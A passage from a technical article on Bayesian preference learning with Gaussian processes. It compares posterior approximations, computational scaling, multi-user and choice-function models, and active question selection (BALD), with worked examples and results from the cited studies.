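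The approximate evidence is also inaccurate. The two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, so the exact evidence is 0.5 at any noise level, and one answer can't help us choose between noise levels. The Laplace approximation gives 0.49 at the higher noise level and 0.38 at the lower one, so using it would lead us to choose the noisier model without reason.

These errors needn't affect which option the model predicts will win, since every method here still gives A the higher probability. Counting wrong predictions, as Chu and Ghahramani did in their experiments, is therefore a poor test of whether the probabilities are right. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of approximation methods for regression, notes that a posterior usually becomes closer to a Gaussian as the number of observations grows, so more data also helps. But if each new question concerns new options, there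 may never be many answers about any one option.

### Matching moments or minimising divergence

Expectation propagation also ends with a Gaussian, but chooses it by its mean and variance instead of its peak. It replaces each factor $\Phi(z_i)$ with a Gaussian factor and improves these one at a time. To update a factor, it removes that factor from the current approximation, multiplies by the true $\Phi(z_i)$, and computes the mean and variance of the result with formulas like the two above. It then picks the Gaussian factor that gives the same mean and variance. It repeats these updates until the factors stop changing, although convergence isn't guaranteed. With only one answer, a single update gives the exact mean and variance.

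Variational inference turns the problem into an optimisation. It picks the Gaussian $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln P(\text{data} \mid f)\big] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}),$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. This expression never exceeds the log evidence, and the shortfall is the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior. The method strongly penalises a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so it tends to choose a Gaussian that is too narrow.

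The table shows the result of each of these methods for the single answer in favour of A. The last column gives the predicted chance of getting the same answer again.

| Noise variance | Method | Mean of $g$ | Variance of $g$ | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Expectation propagation | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Variational | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Laplace | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
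| 0.02 | Exact | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | Expectation propagation | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | Variational | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | Laplace | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

At the lower noise level, expectation propagation has the right mean and variance, but its prediction of 0.90 is too low because a Gaussian with those moments puts too much probability below zero. The variational Gaussian predicts nearly the right value, although its variance is about half what it should be. An approximation can therefore predict the answer to a repeated question well and still get the uncertainty wrong, which is a problem for methods that use the uncertainty to choose questions.

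*Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) uses a faster variant of variational inference to predict which of two arguments people find more convincing. This variant replaces the product of probit factors with a Gaussian likelihood and handles tens of thousands of arguments and labels.

### The exact posterior

The reasoning for one answer extends to any number of them. Let $M_i = f(v_i) - f(u_i) + e_i$ be the noisy margin in comparison $i$. Before we see any answers, the utilities and the margins are jointly Gaussian. We learn from the answers only that every margin is positive, so the exact posterior is the Gaussian prior on the utilities conditioned on this fact. Such a distribution is called unified skew-normal, and a process with this distribution at every finite set of points is a skew Gaussian process. *Preferential Bayesian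 optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) proves that the posterior takes this form.

We can sample from it in two steps, because the utilities split into a part that follows the margins and an independent remainder:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{Cov}(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{M})\,\text{Cov}(\mathbf{M})^{-1}\,\mathbf{M} + \mathbf{R}.$$

First we draw the margins from their Gaussian distribution, restricted to positive values. Then we draw $\mathbf{R}$ from an ordinary Gaussian and add it to the part determined by the margins. In the one-answer example with noise variance 1, we draw a positive $M$ from a Gaussian with variance 2.73, multiply it by $1.73/2.73 = 0.63$, and add Gaussian noise, also with variance 0.63.

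The exact evidence is the probability that all the margins are positive. For the answers "A over B" and "C over D" it is $0.5 \times 0.71 = 0.36$, against 0.25 if the two comparisons were unrelated. Two answers can therefore provide some evidence about the length scale, which a single answer can't. With many answers, this probability is an integral with one dimension per answer and no simple formula. The posterior is therefore exact in form, but its numbers still come from sampling or numerical integration.

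We can also include ratings by first updating on them with the ordinary Gaussian formulas and then restricting the margins. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) proves that updating a skew Gaussian process on any mixture of numerical measurements, classifications and comparisons gives another skew Gaussian process.

The difficult step is sampling many correlated margins that must all be positive. Drawing from the unrestricted Gaussian and discarding draws with any negative margin quickly becomes impractical, since 50 independent answers would leave about one draw in $10^{15}$. Benavoli and colleagues use linear elliptical slice sampling, which moves along ellipses and samples only from the parts where every margin is positive, so it rejects no draws. Gibbs sampling instead redraws one margin at a time with the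 others fixed, which only requires sampling from a one-dimensional Gaussian truncated at zero.

Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, found Gibbs sampling about three times as fast. They also compared Laplace and expectation propagation with long sampling runs and found that these Gaussian approximations can give inaccurate probabilities for comparisons. The low-noise rows of the table show the same problem on a small scale.

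Researchers disagree about whether computing with the exact posterior is slow. Benavoli and colleagues reported that their method took less time than Laplace in their experiments, but Takeno and colleagues still consider sampling time a possible bottleneck. Laplace remains common. *DT-PBO* (2025) lists Laplace, expectation propagation and sampling as options and uses Laplace for its Gaussian process. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes an advantage of sampling unrelated to skewness. Sampling can draw the hyperparameters along with the utilities, so predictions reflect uncertainty about both. Chu and Ghahramani had thought this might take too much computation to be practical.

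### How the cost grows

The Laplace approximation needs determinants and linear solves with $n \times n$ matrices, which take time proportional to $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of distinct options. Asking more questions about the same options adds terms to $\Lambda$ but doesn't make the matrix larger.

Chu and Ghahramani tested this on the 201 medical documents from their retrieval experiment, using between 100 and 1,000 training pairs. They timed fitting the Gaussian process, including computing the evidence, and fitting the support vector machine. The time for the support vector machine grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2, so ten times as many pairs took about 160 times as long. The time for the Gaussian process hardly changed, but a hundred random pairs already involve about 127 of the 201 documents, so $n$ could not grow much. The time would have grown more if every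 pair had introduced two new documents. Each timing also covers a single fit, and setting the hyperparameters takes many.

Working directly with pairs replaces $n$ by the number of distinct pairs. If people compare every pair among 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs, and because the work grows with the cube, using them takes about 120,000 times as much work as using the 100 utilities. But if 50 questions each use two new options, there are 100 utilities and only 50 pairs, so using the pairs takes about an eighth of the work. With the preference kernel, we can use either utilities or pairs, whichever are fewer, since both describe the same model. With the product preference kernel, we have to use pairs, because that model has no utilities.

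It does have a structure that helps. Suppose we have a number for each ordered pair of options, arranged in an antisymmetric matrix $W$. Many algorithms need only the product of the kernel matrix with these numbers, and for the product preference kernel this is

$$\sum_{c,d} \big[k(a,c)\,k(b,d) - k(a,d)\,k(b,c)\big]\, W_{cd} = 2\,(KWK)_{ab}.$$

For 100 options, the sum on the left has 100 million terms over all pairs (a, b), while the two matrix products on the right take about 2 million multiplications. This saving comes from Kronecker structure, in which the entries of a large matrix are products of the entries of smaller ones. The conjugate gradient method solves a linear system using the matrix only to multiply vectors. If people have compared only some of the pairs, the other entries of $W$ are zero. Chau and colleagues used conjugate gradients in their experiments, and point out that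 most real comparison data are sparse, so the worst case rarely occurs.

### Inducing points and neural networks

When there are too many options even for the utility version, a common approach is to summarise the utility function by its values at $p$ chosen locations, called inducing points. One then infers those values and uses the kernel to fill in the other utilities. This reduces the amount of computation from about $n^3$ to about $np^2$, which is roughly 400 times less for 10,000 options and 500 inducing points.

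*Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* groups the options by their features with a standard clustering algorithm and places the inducing points at the cluster centres. The model could learn better locations during inference, but inference would then no longer be guaranteed to converge.

Inducing points need more careful placement for comparisons than for ratings. Drinks A and C are at positions 0 and 0.2, and an inducing point at 0.1 has a correlation of 0.995 with each of their utilities. But because the two drinks are equally far from it, the model predicts the same utility for both unless another inducing point is close enough to matter. Without one, the model can't learn that C is better, however often people choose it over A. When most comparisons are between close alternatives, the model needs inducing points that let it predict different utilities for them.

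A neural network can replace most of the matrix work. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* trains a Siamese network, which passes both options through the same network and outputs a utility for each and a probability for the pair. Its evaluation time grows linearly with the size of the input rather than cubically. On two benchmark data sets, it was about as accurate as existing methods and took a fraction of the time to evaluate. Researchers also apply the Laplace approximation to neural reward models.

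### Ill-conditioned posteriors

A calculation that is fast enough to run can still be inaccurate if its matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning that the largest eigenvalue is many times the smallest. Solving equations with such a matrix magnifies small errors. Near-duplicate items make the kernel matrix ill-conditioned. The kernel matrix for A and C has eigenvalues of 1.98 and 0.02, a ratio of 100. If the two drinks were 0.02 apart instead of 0.2, the ratio would be 10,000. Chu and Ghahramani recommend adding a small "jitter" to the diagonal when necessary.

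*Adaptive KappaSharp* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines another cause, which arises when a system searches for the best option by asking about two new options every time. Comparing only A with B and C with D leaves the two pairs unlinked, so the matrix $\Lambda$ has rank 2 instead of 4. In general, its rank is the number of options minus the number of separate groups of linked options. When every question uses two new options, the answers constrain at most about half of the directions in which the utilities can vary. Only the prior constrains the rest, so the curvature $K^{-1} + \Lambda$ can be far weaker in those directions.

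Their remedy adds a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i f_i^2$ to the Laplace objective, with

$$r_i = \frac{\eta^2}{\eta + (K^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

The penalty is larger for options that the prior constrains less. The method sets $\eta$ to the smallest value that reduces the ratio of eigenvalues $\kappa$ to $\kappa^{0.9}$, for example from 10,000 to about 4,000. It uses the penalty to find the peak but not to compute the covariance, since the answers haven't reduced the uncertainty in the unconstrained directions. The adaptive version applies the penalty only when the model's predictions for recent comparisons have had high confidence.

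Shao and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated problems with 5 to 20 features, including the tuning of a controller for plasma treatment. They ran each problem with 60 random seeds and 50 questions per run, and measured the utility of the best option found, relative to the standard Laplace method. The adaptive version was significantly better on five problems, by 9.7% to 24.0%, and not significantly worse on any. Applying the penalty at every step also helped on five problems but hurt on two. Across five different sets of starting comparisons, the adaptive version had 18 significant gains and 2 losses in 55 tests. They did not correct for multiple testing, though chance alone would produce only one or two gains.

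The gains may have little to do with numerical accuracy. Using the correction only to guide Newton's method, without moving the peak, significantly improved results on just one of eight problems. Changing only the covariance also improved just one. Most of the benefit came from moving the peak, which pulled the estimated utilities towards zero. But Laplace already understates the gap in the one-answer example, and the missing links between groups are not an error, because the exact posterior lacks them too. More likely, smaller estimated gaps made the system give more weight to uncertainty when it chose its next question, so it explored more. The experiments can't settle this because they measured the options found, not the accuracy of the posterior.

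Reusing one option from the previous question, which keeps all the comparisons linked, gave worse results on seven problems and better results on none. Shao and colleagues also tried expectation propagation and Gibbs sampling on four problems. Expectation propagation did worse than standard Laplace on all four, and Gibbs sampling did worse than standard Laplace on three. But both used a different rule for choosing questions, so the results don't show which posterior was better.

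## Several people, several criteria

A recommender system may have thousands of users but only a few answers from each. To predict one user's answers from another's, a model has to assume something about how similar the two users are. A Gaussian process can express this assumption with a second kernel, defined over users.

### Multiplying a kernel over people by a kernel over pairs

Let $f(u, a)$ be the utility of option a to person u. Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, give it the prior covariance $\kappa(u, v)\,k(a, c)$, where $\kappa$ compares people by features such as age and region. Each person's preference function is $g_u(a, b) = f(u, a) - f(u, b)$, and taking differences gives

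$$\text{Cov}[g_u(a,b),\, g_v(c,d)] = \kappa(u, v)\,\big[k(a,c) + k(b,d) - k(a,d) - k(b,c)\big].$$

The kernel over people scales the preference kernel. Take the drinks A, B, C and D at positions 0, 2, 0.2 and 2.2 again, with a noise variance of 1. If one person prefers A to B, the chance that a second person prefers C to D is:

| Similarity $\kappa$ between the two people | Chance that the second prefers C to D |
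|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.29 |

If $\kappa$ is a squared exponential kernel, it can't be negative, so two people can be unrelated but never opposites. Two people with identical features must have identical utilities. How similar two people are depends on their features, and the answers affect this only through the fitted length scales.

Bonilla and colleagues tested the model on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people in Japan. They described each person with 85 features, including gender, age and region. They fitted the length scales to answers from 50 people and made recommendations to new people. The fitted length scales led to significantly better recommendations than the default settings. This doesn't show that the people's features helped, because the fitting also adjusted the length scales for the sushi's features.

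### Learning who resembles whom from the answers

Houlsby and colleagues (2012) give each person a weighted mix of $D$ shared preference functions:

$$g_u(a, b) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_{u,d}\, h_d(a, b).$$

One shared function might be higher for less sweet drinks and another for cheaper ones. Each $h_d$ has a Gaussian process prior with the preference kernel, and the weights are Gaussian with mean zero. For given weights, the covariance between two people's preferences is the preference kernel multiplied by $\sum_d w_{u,d} w_{v,d}$. This sum replaces $\kappa(u, v)$, but the model learns it from the answers. It can also be negative, so someone with opposite tastes is as informative as someone with the same tastes.

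In the basic version, the weights of different people are independent. One person's first answer therefore doesn't help predict anyone else's, and the model can detect similarities between people only when they answer the same or similar questions.

How quickly it does so depends on $D$, the number of shared functions. Suppose two people answer a series of unrelated questions without noise. If the angle between their weight vectors is $\theta$ degrees, they agree on each question with probability $1 - \theta/180$. With one shared function, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, so a single agreement means they will always agree. With two functions, every angle is equally likely, and the chance of another agreement is 0.67 after one agreement and 0.92 after ten in a row. With 20 functions, most pairs of weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, and these chances are only 0.51 and 0.59. In practice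 the model can combine evidence from many people, and Houlsby and colleagues found that 20 functions still worked well on data they had generated with five.

A second version adds user features by giving people with similar features correlated weights. Averaging over the weights gives a prior covariance of $D\,\kappa(u, v)$ times the preference kernel, which matches Bonilla and colleagues' covariance apart from the constant $D$. But with a limited number of shared functions, the model can still learn from the answers that two people with similar features disagree.

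*Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, uses a hierarchical model in which each person's utilities come from a shared Gaussian prior. The model learns the prior's mean and covariance from the group, without assuming which people are alike. The algorithm alternates between estimating each person's utilities under the current prior and re-estimating the prior from everyone's utilities.

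They tested it on 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, who had each compared 576 pairs of sound samples. For each person, they learned the prior from the others and compared its predictions with those of an uninformative prior. Where the two disagreed, the learned prior was right more often, especially when the person had given few answers.

### Five data sets with 100 users

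Houlsby and colleagues compared these approaches on 100 users from each of five data sets. They trained on 20 random comparisons per user for the sushi, film and election data, 15 for the Jura data and 30 for the synthetic data, and repeated this 25 times. They did not use the rule for choosing questions that they introduced in the same paper. The table gives the average share of test comparisons that each model got wrong.

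| Data set | Shared functions | Shared functions with user features | Hierarchical | Kernel over people times kernel over pairs | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.266 | 0.187 |
| MovieLens films | 0.166 | 0.182 | 0.168 | 0.302 | 0.217 |
| UK election, 2010 | 0.123 | 0.199 | 0.077 | 0.401 | 0.300 |
| Jura metals | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.181 |
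| Synthetic | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.175 | 0.157 | 0.226 |

Sharing functions among users reduced the error on all five data sets. The product of kernels was the most accurate model on the synthetic data, where users with similar features had similar preferences. On the four real data sets, the product was less accurate than fitting a separate model to each user. Houlsby and colleagues conclude that users with similar features did not seem to have similar preferences in the real data.

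Wrongly assuming that people have similar tastes makes predictions worse because the model treats irrelevant answers as evidence. If it assumes a similarity of 0.8 between two people whose tastes are unrelated, one answer from the first moves its prediction for the second from 0.50 to 0.66. Answers from more such people can lead the model to make wrong predictions with high confidence.

The product model's high error probably overstates the harm from user features, because Houlsby and colleagues reimplemented the model and set its length scales by a different method than they used for the other models. Adding user features to the shared-function model is a cleaner test. It raised the error slightly on sushi, from 0.163 to 0.171, and much more on the election data, from 0.123 to 0.199.

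One safeguard would be to give each person some private tastes, just as a private utility can be added for each option. If the features turned out to be useless, fitting a large private component would bring the model close to a separate model for each person.

The hierarchical model's low error of 0.077 on the election data is probably due to its shared mean. These data record votes for parties, and a few parties beat the rest in most places. The shared-function model has no shared mean, so without user features it predicts a probability of 0.50 on every question for a user who has given no answers, however strongly all the other users agree.

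The shared-function model was faster than the other multi-user models. Training on the sushi dataset took about 4 seconds, compared with 20 for the hierarchical model and 215 for the product of kernels. Separate models for each user took less than a second.

### A consensus and personal departures from it

Simpson and Gurevych, in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, add a consensus utility $t$ to the personal mix:

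$$f(u, a) = t(a) + \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_{u,c}\, v_c(a).$$

The shared functions $v_c$ now apply to single options instead of pairs, so the model can rank the options for each person as well as for the group. Suppose the consensus and the personal part each account for half the variance of a person's utilities, and the model uses no user features. Any two people then have a similarity of 0.5, and if one person prefers A to B, the chance that another person prefers C to D rises to 0.60.

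Earlier multi-user models needed more memory as the data grew. Simpson and Gurevych avoid this by updating on a random batch of comparisons at each step and storing the functions only at the inducing points. They tested the model on the same collection of sushi rankings, using ten kinds of sushi in the first two tests and 100 in the third. The table shows the share of test comparisons that each model predicted correctly.

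| Model | 100 people, 5 answers each | 100 people, 20 answers each | 5,000 people, 10 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function for everyone | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Separate models | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Houlsby and colleagues' shared functions | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Consensus plus personal mix | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Consensus plus personal mix, with user features | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

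With 20 answers per person, separate models were nearly as good as any of the others. User features again added little, except perhaps with five answers per person. Many of these differences are small given standard deviations of up to 0.02.

Their larger test used arguments from online debates, covering both sides of 16 topics. The researchers trained on 31 of the 32 sides and tested on the remaining one. On average, 1,442 crowd workers made about 16,400 training comparisons covering 1,052 arguments, judging which of two arguments was more convincing.

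The new model predicted the consensus with an accuracy of 0.79, against 0.77 for a single utility function and 0.75 for a method that treats disagreement between workers as error. For individual workers, the accuracies were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.69. Removing the consensus lowered the new model's accuracy for individual workers to 0.68, probably because many workers had given few answers.

Modelling personal tastes improved the accuracy of the argument rankings by a small but statistically significant amount, though the predicted probabilities were slightly worse than those of the single utility function.

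### When one person can't choose

One person can also have conflicting criteria. A buyer may find one laptop faster and another lighter, and be unable to choose between them. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* models such a person with several hidden utilities $u_1, \ldots, u_d$, each with its own Gaussian process prior. The person may keep more than one option from a set, and rejects an option only if another is better on every utility.

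With noise, the probabilities for a pair of options are

$$P(\text{keep only } a) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i(a) - u_i(b)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{keep only } b) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i(b) - u_i(a)}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the person keeps both with the remaining probability. With one utility, the two products add up to one. The person then always chooses, and the model reduces to Chu and Ghahramani's.

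A person may keep both options because their utilities conflict, whereas in the threshold model keeping both means that the options are about equally good. The child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony may have two strong, conflicting utilities, such as usefulness and excitement. Adding a bell can make the bicycle slightly better on both, and the child may still be unable to choose.

An answer of "I can't choose" is therefore evidence of a conflict, and the kernel extends this evidence to similar pairs. The table shows the predictions for C and D after one answer about A and B. The model has two hidden utilities with the same kernel, and $\sigma = 1$.

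| Answer about A and B | Keeps only C | Keeps only D | Keeps both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Keeps only A | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Keeps both | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Forcing the person to choose between A and B would wrongly suggest that they prefer one. But a person may also keep both laptops because they don't yet know what they will use a laptop for. The model also represents this uncertainty with several utilities, so it can't distinguish the uncertainty from a real conflict.

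The answers show only whether one option beats another on every utility. Swapping the labels of two utilities also changes nothing, so the posterior has several equally high peaks. The Laplace approximation doesn't suit a posterior of this shape, and Benavoli and colleagues use variational inference instead.

The number of utilities is chosen by how well the model predicts each choice from all the others. In a simulation with two true utilities and 50 choices from sets of three, the log score was −882 for one utility, −34 for two, −42 for three and −50 for four. One utility scores so low because a model with only one cannot account for a person who keeps two options.

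To test the model's predictions, they used five engineering and environmental data sets, each with three measured outputs, which they treated as the hidden utilities. In a 3D printing data set, for example, the outputs were roughness, strength and elongation. The model correctly predicted 88% to 93% of the choices between two options.

They also tested three models that can't represent "both": the utility model, the product preference kernel and a Gaussian process trained on both orders. For these, they replaced each "both" with whichever option was better on two of the three outputs, a rule that can create cycles. The choice model beat the best of the three by 3 to 5 percentage points on four data sets and lost by 2 on the fifth.

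The researchers generated every choice with the model's own rule, so these results show the value of recording "both" when that rule is true. They don't show that people reject an option only when another is better in every respect.

### Matching people to language models

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) introduces CUPID, a system that helps a person choose a large language model. The person compares two models' responses to the same prompt, and CUPID learns from the choice with a probit Gaussian process. The person may care about accuracy, cost or speed without being able to say how much, so the utility $f(z, a)$ of language model $a$ depends on a hidden objective $z$.

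CUPID keeps a probability $b(z)$ for each objective and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer:

$$b_{\text{new}}(z) \propto b(z)\, P(\text{answer} \mid z, \text{data}).$$

Suppose low cost and high accuracy each start with probability 0.5. If the person makes a choice that has probability 0.8 under low cost and 0.3 under high accuracy, the probability of low cost rises to 0.73. CUPID then averages the utilities, weighted by these probabilities, so a large advantage on one objective can make up for a weakness on another. A choice function doesn't allow this trade-off, because an option has to win on every utility.

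CUPID also subtracts a penalty for expensive models when the budget is running low, and accepts comments such as "I need a cheap model". A separate language model reads each comment and marks the candidates that fit, which raises their scores.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested CUPID on 25 OpenAI models, using a language model to simulate the users. Each user had five to nine objectives, and the researchers ran four types of user five times each. CUPID found a suitable model in all 20 runs, at an average cost of about 6 cents. A simple method that usually picks the current favourite and sometimes tries another at random succeeded in 17 runs at about the same cost. A method based on the public leaderboard LMArena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model, succeeded in 13 runs and cost about 9 cents.

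The difference between 20 and 17 successes could easily be chance. Without the comments, CUPID still succeeded in every run, but it took 2.8 rounds on average instead of 1.9.

In a blinded study, 51 people used CUPID and the LMArena method side by side, for text or for images. They rated CUPID's selections as better value and of similar or higher quality. The quality advantage grew as participants' objectives became less explicit, which is where inferring hidden objectives should help most. The cost advantage is less surprising, since the LMArena method ignored cost.

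The Gaussian process itself doesn't use the content of the responses. If someone rejects a response because of a factual error, CUPID records only that they preferred the other model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding the content to the kernel.

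## Choosing which comparison to ask for next

People will answer only a limited number of questions, and even 100 options form 4,950 pairs. A system can learn more from the same number of answers if it uses the earlier answers to choose each new question. An acquisition rule scores every candidate pair, and the system asks about the pair with the highest score.

The right rule for choosing the next comparison depends on how the answers will be used. A researcher who wants to predict all of a person's future choices has to learn the whole preference function. An audiologist adjusting one hearing aid needs only the best setting, and gains little from asking which of two bad settings is worse.

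### Asking where plausible functions disagree

For learning the whole function, a natural score is the information that an answer is expected to give about the utility function $f$. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 for a coin toss, 0.47 when $p = 0.9$ and 0 when the answer is certain. The direct way to score a question is to work out how far the answer $y$ would reduce the entropy of $f$ on average. But $f$ has infinitely many values, so its entropy is poorly defined. The system would also need a new posterior for each possible answer to each question, or 9,900 posteriors for 100 options.

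In 2011 Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by swapping the roles of $f$ and $y$:

$$H[f] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H[f \mid y] \;=\; H[y] - \mathbb{E}_f\, H[y \mid f].$$

The two sides are equal because each is $H[f] + H[y]$ minus the joint entropy of $f$ and $y$. The right-hand side is easier to compute because it needs only the current posterior and entropies of a yes-or-no answer. It is large when the model's overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible function predicts an answer confidently, which means that the plausible functions predict different answers. The rule is therefore called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

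The rule has a closed form when $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$ and the posterior is approximately Gaussian. Let $m$ and $v$ be the posterior mean and variance of $g(a, b)$. The model's probability of a "yes" is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1+v})$, which gives the first entropy. For the second, Houlsby and colleagues noticed that $h(\Phi(g))$ is almost exactly the bell curve $e^{-g^2/(\pi \ln 2)}$, with an error below 0.003. The average of a bell curve over a Gaussian has a simple formula, so the score is

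$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{v + C^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(v + C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04.$$

The table applies this to drinks A (at position 0), B (2), C (0.2), D (2.2) and E (10) after one answer favouring A over B. It uses the exact posterior means and variances, and the last three columns are in bits.

| Next question | Probability of "yes" | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty if $f$ were known | BALD score |
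|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B again | 0.72 | 0.854 | 0.608 | 0.246 |
| C over D | 0.71 | 0.865 | 0.610 | 0.255 |
| A over C | 0.52 | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.017 |
| A over E | 0.60 | 0.972 | 0.593 | 0.379 |

Uncertainty sampling, a simpler rule based only on how uncertain the predicted answer is, would select A and C. This is the worst of the four comparisons, because A and C are near-duplicates and the choice between them would be mostly noise. BALD would select A and E.

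When the model expects two options to be equally good and $v$ is small, the score is about $0.46v$ bits. Under the squared exponential kernel, the prior variance $v$ for two close options is roughly the square of the distance between them, measured in length scales. Halving the distance therefore cuts the score to about a quarter.

The rule considers only the next question, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. Its result also depends on the posterior used. Suppose people answer very reliably, with a noise variance of 0.02, and someone has just preferred A to B. Asking the same question again would give 0.17 bits of information under the exact posterior. The formula gives 0.39 bits with expectation propagation's Gaussian and 0.61 with Laplace's, so both approximations overestimate how useful it is to repeat the question.

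### Ten more questions per user

Houlsby and colleagues tested the rule in 2012 on the five data sets from their multi-user experiments, now with up to 1,000 users each. On the sushi, film and synthetic data, each user started with 5 answered comparisons, and the system chose 10 more to ask about from a pool of 35. The pools for the election and Jura data were smaller. The table shows the share of test comparisons that two of their models predicted incorrectly after the 10 extra comparisons.

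| Data set | Shared functions: BALD | Uncertainty | Random | Separate models: BALD | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.153 | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.259 | 0.268 |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.197 | 0.212 |
| MovieLens films | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.195 | 0.225 | 0.235 | 0.248 |
| UK election, 2010 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.151 | 0.332 | 0.346 | 0.338 |
| Jura metals | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.197 |

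A third model used shared functions with user features, which brings the total to 15 combinations of model and data set. BALD had a lower error than random questions in all 15. It was significantly better than uncertainty sampling in 9 and significantly worse in 2. It did worst against uncertainty sampling on the election data with user features, where its error was 0.202 and that of uncertainty sampling was 0.158. User features had already made the model inaccurate on those data, and an inaccurate model also gives poor estimates of which questions are informative.

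With shared functions, most of the gain over random questions came from avoiding predictable answers, which uncertainty sampling also does. The extra step of discounting noisy questions helped less, probably because these pools contained few near-duplicates. Discounting should matter more in a continuous space of options, where the system can propose two that are almost identical.

### Teaching a robot by comparison

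Choosing questions well matters in robotics because a person has to watch two complete movements before giving one answer. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) combines BALD's criterion with Chu and Ghahramani's model. The options are trajectories, which record what the robot did from start to finish. A few features, such as average speed and the distance to the nearest car, summarise each trajectory, and the utility (which roboticists call a reward) is a Gaussian process on those features. Earlier active methods mostly assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features.

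Their kernel is a squared exponential with a correction that sets the utility of one reference trajectory $o$ to zero:

$$k(a, b) - k(a, o)\,k(b, o).$$

They note that this loses no generality, since only differences in utility count. This is true of which functions are possible, but the correction also changes how probable each one is. It understates the uncertainty about options near the reference, even though the choice of reference is supposed to be arbitrary. If drink A were the reference, the prior variance of $g(A, B)$ would fall from 1.73 to 0.98, and the BALD score of that question before any answers would fall from 0.38 to 0.28 bits. Their printed score also differs from the formula above because it uses a noise variance of $2\sigma^2$ in its first term and effectively $\sigma^2$ in its second.

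The first experiments simulated people with known rewards in two environments. In Driver, a car responds to another car cutting in, and in Tosser, a robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) added Swimmer, a three-link robot described by ten raw measurements instead of hand-designed features. Each learner asked up to 200 questions.

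When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted preferences better than the linear model, whose results varied widely from run to run. The linear model learned faster when the true reward was linear, although the Gaussian process caught up in Driver and Tosser. In Swimmer, it was still behind after 200 questions. Choosing questions by information gain was also clearly better than choosing them at random, though this partly depended on the test set. Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car edging back and forth, so the researchers tested on a deliberately varied set. They warn that random questions would look just as good on a test set full of dull trajectories.

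In the user study, ten people taught a real robot arm to play a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no data on the scores or the target locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus 5 random questions for testing, then rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

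| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures. The test contained only 50 answers, and the difference in accuracy is about six of them, so the ratings are the stronger evidence. The task also suited the Gaussian process, because a reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, never at a target in the middle. The linear method could have done better with other features, such as the distance to each target, but someone would have had to know where the targets were.

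### From the whole function to the best option

BALD wastes questions on parts of the function that cannot contain the best option. Choosing questions to maximise information about which option is best would avoid this, but Bıyık and colleagues explain that it is impractical for their model. They would have to draw many random functions from the posterior, keep only those with a particular maximiser, and repeat this for every possible maximiser.

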